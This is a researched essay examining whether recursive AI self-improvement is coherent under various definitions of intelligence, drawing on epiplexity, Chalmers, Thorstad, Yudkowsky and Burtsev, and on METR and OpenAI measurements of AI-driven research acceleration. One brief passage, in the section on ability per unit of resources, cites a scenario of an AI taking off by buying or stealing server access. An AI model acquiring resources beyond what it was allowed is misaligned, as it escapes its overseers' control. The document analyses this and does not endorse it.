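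Suppose AlphaZero plays 50 million games, and a fixed formula supplies the "random" numbers it needs. The trained player can then be described by the original program plus the number 50 million, which takes 26 bits to write. It therefore has almost the same algorithmic information as the untrained player, even though it is superhuman and the untrained player makes nearly random moves.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show how poorly the standard theory describes learning. The trained network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Anyone with unlimited computing power could immediately recreate this information from the short original program. A person who wants to play a strong game tonight doesn't have that power, so for them the program and the trained network are very different.

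Yampolskiy gives another argument that ignores time. He argues that if a program changes itself and then solves a problem, the change was part of its solution, so it must have been able to solve the problem from the start. This is true in the sense that the original program would eventually reach the answer. In the same sense, the untrained AlphaZero could already play superhuman chess, although it first had to play 50 million games against itself.

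In a broader reply, *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) agrees that a closed system can't increase its algorithmic information, but denies that it must do so to become more capable. He says that assuming a designer must be as smart as what it builds is like saying "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

His main example is a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe. Life evolves there and, over trillions of years, develops into a civilisation that spans many galaxies. By definition, the civilisation and everything it has learned contain about 400 bits of algorithmic information. A single member contains far more, because a description of one individual also has to specify where it is in that enormous universe. Yet the civilisation is clearly more capable than any one of its members.

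A mathematical result seems to support Mahoney's side. A program that can always tell whether other programs up to some size will eventually stop can't be much smaller than that size itself. This may suggest that a mind has to gain algorithmic information to solve harder problems.

Yudkowsky replies that the result sets only an upper limit. A 500-bit program can't solve the problem for all programs much longer than 500 bits, but a typical 500-bit program may fall far short of this limit. Adding bits doesn't help by itself, since random bits add no mathematical knowledge.

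Yudkowsky accepts that closed minds have some limit. The busy beaver problem is to find the longest time a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops, not counting machines that run for ever. He expects that even a civilisation of the kind he imagines could not solve it for machines with 100 states. This limit still leaves room for mathematical ability far beyond human ability.

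Aaronson and colleagues describe an older measure, the physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth, that does count time. An object's logical depth is roughly how long its shortest program takes to produce it. A file of zeros and a record of coin tosses are both shallow, because their shortest programs print them quickly. The trained AlphaZero is probably deep. Logical depth is very hard to estimate, though, and it can be low for interesting objects that take little time to make. A closed system could produce something infinitely deep only by computing for infinitely many steps.

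### Conclusions that take work to reach

Mathematics consists largely of conclusions drawn from axioms. A short list of axioms determines everything one can prove from it, so a proof adds almost no algorithmic information. One can describe a proof by stating the theorem and asking for the first valid proof in alphabetical order. This description may fit on one page even if the proof fills a library.

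The description is of little use to someone who wants to read the proof. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, a search through every string of that length could take up to 2^1000 checks, or about 10^301. A mathematician who finds the proof by a better method has gained something valuable, even though the proof was implicit in the axioms.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple example of how to measure such a gain. A file contains n digits, all of them 0 except for a single 1, which is equally likely to be anywhere. The complete file determines the position of the 1, but a program has time to inspect only b digits. On average, it learns

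log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits

about the position. If n is 1,024, the position is worth 10 bits. The program learns 2.8 bits on average from 256 digits, 5.5 bits from 512, and 8 bits from 768. The file does not change, and no new information enters it. More computation only gives the program access to more of what is already there, up to the fixed maximum of 10 bits.

Some subjects eventually run out of new conclusions. Yampolskiy's example is checkers, which programmers have completely solved. Mathematics never runs out, because there are always larger numbers or longer programs to ask about.

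Counting conclusions is a poor measure of knowledge, however, because a pocket calculator can produce endless facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, most of which are not worth storing. But however conclusions are counted, if each takes at least one step, reaching infinitely many by a given date requires infinitely many steps. Storing them all would also require unlimited memory, unless a short program could regenerate them when needed.

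Computation also needs some way to distinguish good results from bad ones. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that learns only to imitate its predecessor's output. At best, it becomes an exact copy. If it learns from a limited sample, it will usually do worse, because rare outputs are sometimes missing. In their simplest model, a generation that learns from N samples loses 1/N of its diversity on average. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations.

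AlphaZero also learned from data it generated itself, but the rules of the game determined who won. Similarly, a proof checker can test whether a mathematical proof is valid, and a stopwatch can test whether a program that rewrites itself has become faster. In these cases a system can reach many new conclusions with almost no outside data.

### Information for observers with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure an observer can learn from data within a fixed amount of computing time. They call it "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity.

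To calculate it, one considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit. Each program has a total cost in bits:

total cost = length of the program + bits needed to encode the data with its help

The best program is the one with the lowest total. Epiplexity is the length of that program, which holds the patterns the observer can use. The rest of the total is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

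Encrypted data show why the time limit matters. A standard pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a billion bits that look like coin tosses. With unlimited time, an observer could try every key and discover that the whole file follows from 256 bits and a short program. Within any practical time limit, the observer finds no pattern to learn, so for that observer the generator has created about a billion bits of entropy and close to zero epiplexity.

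Other calculations create structure too. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | How training went | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
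|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are about equally short, and each calculation took the same number of steps. By the standard theory, none of them adds more than a few bits. But a model with limited computing power has a great deal to learn from rule 54's output, including patterns that move across the row and collide in regular ways.

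There is some evidence that epiplexity reflects useful knowledge. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two orders, the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. This order gave higher epiplexity, and models trained on it were about as good at chess puzzles as those trained on the first and clearly better at judging who was ahead. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, since the structure it measures may be irrelevant to that task.

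Higher epiplexity also doesn't always mean that the observer understands more. When Finzi and colleagues gave models more computing power to predict rule 54, epiplexity first rose as the models learned more of the moving patterns. Beyond a certain point it fell abruptly, probably because the models had learned to apply the simple rule step by step and no longer needed the patterns. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual, and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data. Still, an observer with infinite computing power might need only a short program for a world with simple laws, so its epiplexity could be small.

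Epiplexity can't exceed the length of the data by more than a constant, because an observer can always store the data verbatim rather than use a longer program. Finzi and colleagues calculate that, for data that follow the usual scaling laws, epiplexity approaches a finite limit as computing power increases, and that this limit rises with the size of the dataset. With the data exponent of 0.28 from the Chinchilla formula, ten times as much data would raise the limit about fivefold.

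For epiplexity to become infinite by some date, the observer would therefore need an infinite amount of data by then. The data could come from outside, which would require unlimited bandwidth, or the system could generate them itself, as AlphaZero did. Each new bit takes at least one step to generate, so generating the data would again require infinitely many steps in a finite time.

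## Whether recursive self-improvement makes sense under each definition

Recursive self-improvement requires some ability to increase from one AI system to the next, with each increase causing further increases. It doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Whether an ability can increase this way depends on which ability is meant.

### The argument, premise by premise

For any ability X, the argument needs four premises:

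1. Some AI system has X.
2. X includes skill at building systems with more X.
3. A gain in X improves this skill so much that the next gain is at least as large.
4. Each system uses its skill, so the loop repeats.

If all four premises are true, X passes any finite level after enough rounds. The premises don't determine when this happens, because they don't specify how long a round takes.

Chalmers's 2010 version expresses the gains as proportions. Suppose the first machine beyond the human level is 10% more intelligent than its designers. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, the machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 such steps, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine's designers. Chalmers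 called the thesis "the key issue" in a 2012 reply to critics, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish so quickly that the machines keep improving but never pass a fixed level.

Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If the first designer has intelligence A = 1 and each machine's A is 10% higher than its designer's, the thesis holds for A. On the scale A/(1 + A), the same machines improve by 4.8%, then 4.5%, then by less and less, and the total improvement never reaches 100%. Anyone who asserts the thesis therefore has to specify a scale.

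### How Chalmers avoids defining intelligence

Chalmers has a second version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. Let G be any mental capacity for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to create systems with G. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will rise from generation to generation unless something intervenes. If H is an ability that people care about and that tends to rise with G, an explosion in G will also lead to an explosion in H.

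For example, G might be skill at programming AI systems and H skill at diagnosing diseases, and we don't have to decide whether either is intelligence.

This answers critics who think general intelligence is a confused idea, but it requires someone to find a capacity that behaves like G and then show that H keeps rising with it. If H is the percentage of correct diagnoses, for example, it levels off near 100% however far G rises.

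### Five definitions

The following table applies the four premises to five definitions of intelligence.

| Definition | Can the loop start? | Can it continue? | Where does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded score | Yes, if the tested skills include AI design | Yes, but the gains must shrink | At or below the maximum |
| Speed | Yes, if the system can already design faster machines | Until experiments, factories or physics set the pace | At a finite speed |
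| Algorithmic information | Barely, without outside data | By roughly log n bits in n rounds | No fixed limit, but more bits may not mean more skill |
| Ability per unit of resources | Yes, if the system can find waste to remove | Until the work needs its minimum resources | At a finite ratio for any given task |
| Skill at AI research | Yes, once the system can contribute | While better research outweighs growing difficulty | Unknown |

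A bounded score can rise in every round indefinitely, but not by the same percentage each time. A system that starts with 50% of answers correct and multiplies its score by 1.1 each round reaches 97% after seven rounds, and an eighth would take it past 100%. Its error rate could still halve every round indefinitely. The same is true of the Legg-Hutter score, which can't exceed 1. What the test measures is a bigger obstacle than its maximum score, because a chess program with a perfect score can't write a chess program and so can't start a loop of self-improvement.

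A faster system can do the same design work sooner. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calculates that ten years of Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip capacity about every two years or less, would make a human-level program 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's work in about two weeks. But a faster system may be unable to design a better one. Hall points out that chimpanzees would never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it.

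Hall suggests that a system may need a certain level of learning ability before it can improve itself without limit. A system that can build its equal hasn't necessarily reached that level. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 would keep improving itself. Sceptics call the idea of self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of self-improving programs had stalled at a low level. Hall finds the example of science more convincing, because there is no evident limit to what scientists can learn together, and a human-level machine could imitate a whole scientific community. This supports continued improvement, but discoveries could take longer and longer even if there is no limit to what can be learned.

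If intelligence is defined as algorithmic information, the argument fails at the second premise. Storing random numbers adds information and takes no skill, so a clever designer has no special advantage in increasing intelligence by this measure.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon define intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Optimization power is an agent's ability to achieve its goals across many domains. They divide by resources because, if two agents achieve equally much, the one that needs far less computing time seems more intelligent.

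Under this definition, an AI system that doubles its ability by taking over ten times as much hardware becomes less intelligent, even though it can now do things it couldn't do before. Its ratio falls to a fifth of what it was. One way Yudkowsky imagines an AI system taking off is by buying or stealing access to more servers, which could lower its intelligence in Muehlhauser and Salamon's sense. With the logarithmic rule for turning compute into ability, the ratio falls from 0.1 at ten units of compute to 0.003 at a thousand.

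Comparing systems with the same budget solves this problem. Recursive self-improvement then makes sense because a system that writes efficient programs can write a more efficient successor, which has more capacity left to find the next saving. For any fixed task, the ratio can become infinite only if the task needs no resources.

### Skill at AI research

If X is skill at AI research, the second premise is true almost by definition. Burtsev measures this skill by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, with the quality standard and prices held constant. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of cost adds the same amount. It is not meant to measure intelligence in general.

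Skill at AI research is easy to confuse with skill at the tasks people use AI for. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. An agent can get better for many generations while its improver stays the same. The survey uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when the improver improves too.

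AlphaZero is a borderline case. As it got better at chess, it produced better games to learn from, which made it better still. But DeepMind's learning algorithm never changed, and the trained player was no better at writing learning algorithms than the untrained one. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this was not recursive self-improvement.

Genewein and colleagues use a wider definition that includes it. They distinguish three ways AI could improve AI, named after human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the code, designs or hardware. "Memetic" improvement works through things a system produces and others reuse, such as tools, proofs and training data (AlphaZero's games, for example). "Cooperative" improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources that a group can use for more agents and further specialisation. They think weak loops of this kind, with people still involved,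 are already running.

The "self" can also be larger than a single program. Burtsev's model treats the whole development process as the system, including human researchers, and extends it to several organisations. Suppose an industry has two companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 at the other. Alone, each company would see its gains die away. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains another 1.1, so the industry as a whole improves itself although neither company does so alone.

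### Recognising a smarter system

Mahoney objected in 2008 that recursive self-improvement could not work. He argued that a system able to build a smarter successor dependably, or to confirm by testing that the successor was smarter, would have to be just as smart itself. He added that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.

The objection does not account for how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. AlphaZero's developers could see that it won at chess even though they could not have beaten it themselves. An AI system could likewise try a thousand small changes to a program, time each version and keep the fastest, without understanding why it is faster.

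Mahoney would not have accepted the last example, because he ruled out random changes that an outside test then selects. That restriction makes the objection stronger, but neither the objection nor his theorem about closed programs covers AI development, where engineers and AI agents use outside tests all the time.

The reply is limited because some results are about as hard to judge as to produce. For example, a government could ask two AI systems for a thirty-year economic plan and have no quick way to tell which plan is better. Mahoney's objection is therefore stronger against self-improvement in general judgement than in speed, efficiency or mathematics.

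### When feedback can't keep up

Genewein and colleagues call a related, unsolved difficulty the "evaluation problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. As AI systems improve faster, developers need feedback that improves just as fast. Without it, self-improvement might stall, or the systems might quickly get worse.

A self-improvement loop can make an AI system worse if most proposed changes are bad and the test for them is unreliable. Suppose every change makes the system either better or worse by the same amount, and the test correctly classifies 60% of good changes and 60% of bad ones. If half of the changes are good, developers who adopt whatever passes will improve the system. But if only one in ten is good, then out of 100 changes the test passes six of the ten good ones and 36 of the 90 bad ones, so the system gets worse.

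The test has to be right 90% of the time to break even when one change in ten is good, and 99% of the time when one in a hundred is good. Improvements usually become rarer as a system gets better, so the same test can be adequate at first and harmful later.

Repeating the test helps if its mistakes are independent. If each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of about 130 independent verdicts is right about 99% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a systematic flaw, such as rewarding answers that merely sound convincing. Liu and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, whose answers can get worse when they try to correct them without outside evidence but can improve when they have reliable information about where the errors are.

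Researchers have proposed several ways to make feedback scale. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. This would remove the risk of adopting a harmful change, but the machine needs a complete description of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Paul Christiano and colleagues suggested breaking a hard task into parts that weaker systems can handle. Developers can also use tools that prove new code meets its specification, but someone still has to write a specification that captures what they want.

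### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the third premise, that gains in intelligence keep producing further gains that are large enough. The explosion he doubts is one that would make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

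Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

Thorstad argues against such growth on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find, since people find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept improving at the rate of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, so companies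 had to put far more labour and money into it.

The figures for chips weaken the third premise less than they seem to. Doubling every two years over those 43 years made chips about three million times as good, while the research needed to sustain that pace grew only eighteen-fold. If better chips had supplied research labour in proportion to their capacity, as AI workers do in models of an efficiency explosion, the supply of labour would have grown far more than the amount needed. But people did the research, and additional AI workers might have had to wait for experiments. The evidence shows that each gain takes more research than the last, but not whether AI systems could supply that research.

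Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth would last is harder to answer. Fast growth over one range of ability is weak evidence that growth would stay fast over the next thousandfold increase. He also asks what a claim such as "intelligence has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years" could mean. That number comes from equating intelligence with hardware and applying Moore's law for fifty years, but nobody thinks that the programs of 2020 were 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1970 in any ordinary sense.

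### Yudkowsky's case from reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are when a mind uses its thinking to improve its own thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k more. When k was below 1, the number of neutrons levelled off. When the physicists raised k to 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

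The doubling took as long as two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same strength of feedback can therefore produce very different speeds. Yudkowsky uses k to sort opinions about AI into three groups, though he doesn't argue that minds behave like uranium.

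If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. One argument that k is below 1 is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step of progress, so returns are logarithmic. If an AI system invests 1,000 units of work and gains log₁₀ 1,000 = 3 units of ability, reinvesting those 3 units raises its ability only to log₁₀ 1,003, or about 3.0013, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing.

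If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually as machines do a growing share of the world's thinking. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy would eventually double every one to twelve months.

If k is well above 1 and there are no long delays, the result is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's argument for this case starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find. People have also benefited from farming, science and computers, but they could never use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their basic mental algorithms. An AI system could do all three, so it should grow faster than anything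 in human history.

Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It suggests that better brains were not too hard for evolution to find, but it covers only half of the loop, because evolution did not become a better designer as brains improved. Assessing the third premise requires knowing how much a better mind helps in designing the next one. Human history doesn't provide this measurement, which is a problem for Yudkowsky and also for Thorstad, since Thorstad's examples come from researchers whose brains did not change.

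### A loop that speeds up and then fades

Yudkowsky's three groups leave out the possibility that k changes along the way. Burtsev's model includes it. Let x be skill at AI research, with today's level at 0 and the best that current methods can achieve at 1. Research becomes harder as x approaches this frontier. The model calculates a reproduction number R, the size of the further improvement that one small improvement brings about:

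R = a × c × (1 − x)/2

The constant a is the strength of the feedback when nothing impedes it. The factor c is the share of AI's contributions that survive testing, review and training to reach the next system. It starts at 1/2 and rises towards 1 as AI systems improve. The factor (1 − x)/2 reflects the growing difficulty.

With a = 6, R starts at 1.5 and climbs to 2.1 as more of AI's contributions get through. Growing difficulty then lowers R to 1 when x is about 0.67 and to 0.6 when x is 0.8. If one ignores the half-year that Burtsev allows for an improvement to feed back into research, progress accelerates while R is above 1 and slows afterwards. The loop amplifies strongly for a while, but nothing becomes infinite because skill never passes 1.

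Such a loop can still bring human-level AI and superintelligence much sooner. Burtsev places them at x = 0.5 and x = 0.8, which the model reaches after 24 and 96 years, respectively, without feedback from AI. With a = 6 it takes 8.4 and 11.1 years, and with a = 15 it takes 4.5 and just under 5. Even when a is 0.5 and R stays far below 1, superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback.

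These times are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the values of a to illustrate different outcomes, since nobody has measured a. The frontier can also move. If a new kind of AI doubled the highest achievable skill when x was 0.8, then in the case with a = 6, R would jump from 0.6 to 3.6 and a second period of acceleration would begin.

### What METR found at Anthropic

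By late 2026, researchers had begun to measure the loop inside AI companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

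At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR guesses that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the 80% applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI has added about 0.7 times the old pace. This is evidence for a working self-improvement loop, though people are still part of it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

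The size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give speed-ups from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and the newest models are close to the top scores on many of them. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster.

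Measures of activity are less reliable than measures of results. In a July note about Anthropic, METR (2026) listed reasons why the amount of new code may overstate progress. AI might write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It might also speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than twentyfold, when such code has only 5% to 20% of the value of normal code. At 5%, twenty times as much code is worth no more than the original amount of normal code.

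### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up as much because research has many other bottlenecks. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

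That ratio shows how easily a measure can become infinite without meaning anything. If all of OpenAI's researchers took a day off and left their agents running, the ratio for that day would be infinite, even though the agents would be doing nothing new.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It tracks research inputs, such as the use of agents and its cost relative to human labour, and three outputs: lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI describes the agents' performance as still uneven. Code and experiments measure activity, so of the three outputs only the index can show whether the models are improving faster.

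### Why these measurements can't reveal an infinity

A limited record of growth, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, doesn't determine what comes next. An index that gained one point in one year and two in the next could go on to grow linearly, grow exponentially or become infinite at a finite date.

Real records cover more than two years, but they leave the same kind of doubt. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability since 2023. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, and the line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

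According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year is a long time at the current pace, but the third premise also concerns every later round.

Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. More spending can speed up research while R stays below 1, and a loop with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to measure, over several development cycles, how much each improvement helps with the next and how much harder the next has become. If a cycle takes half a year, as Burtsev assumes, the year of faster progress that METR studied covers two cycles.
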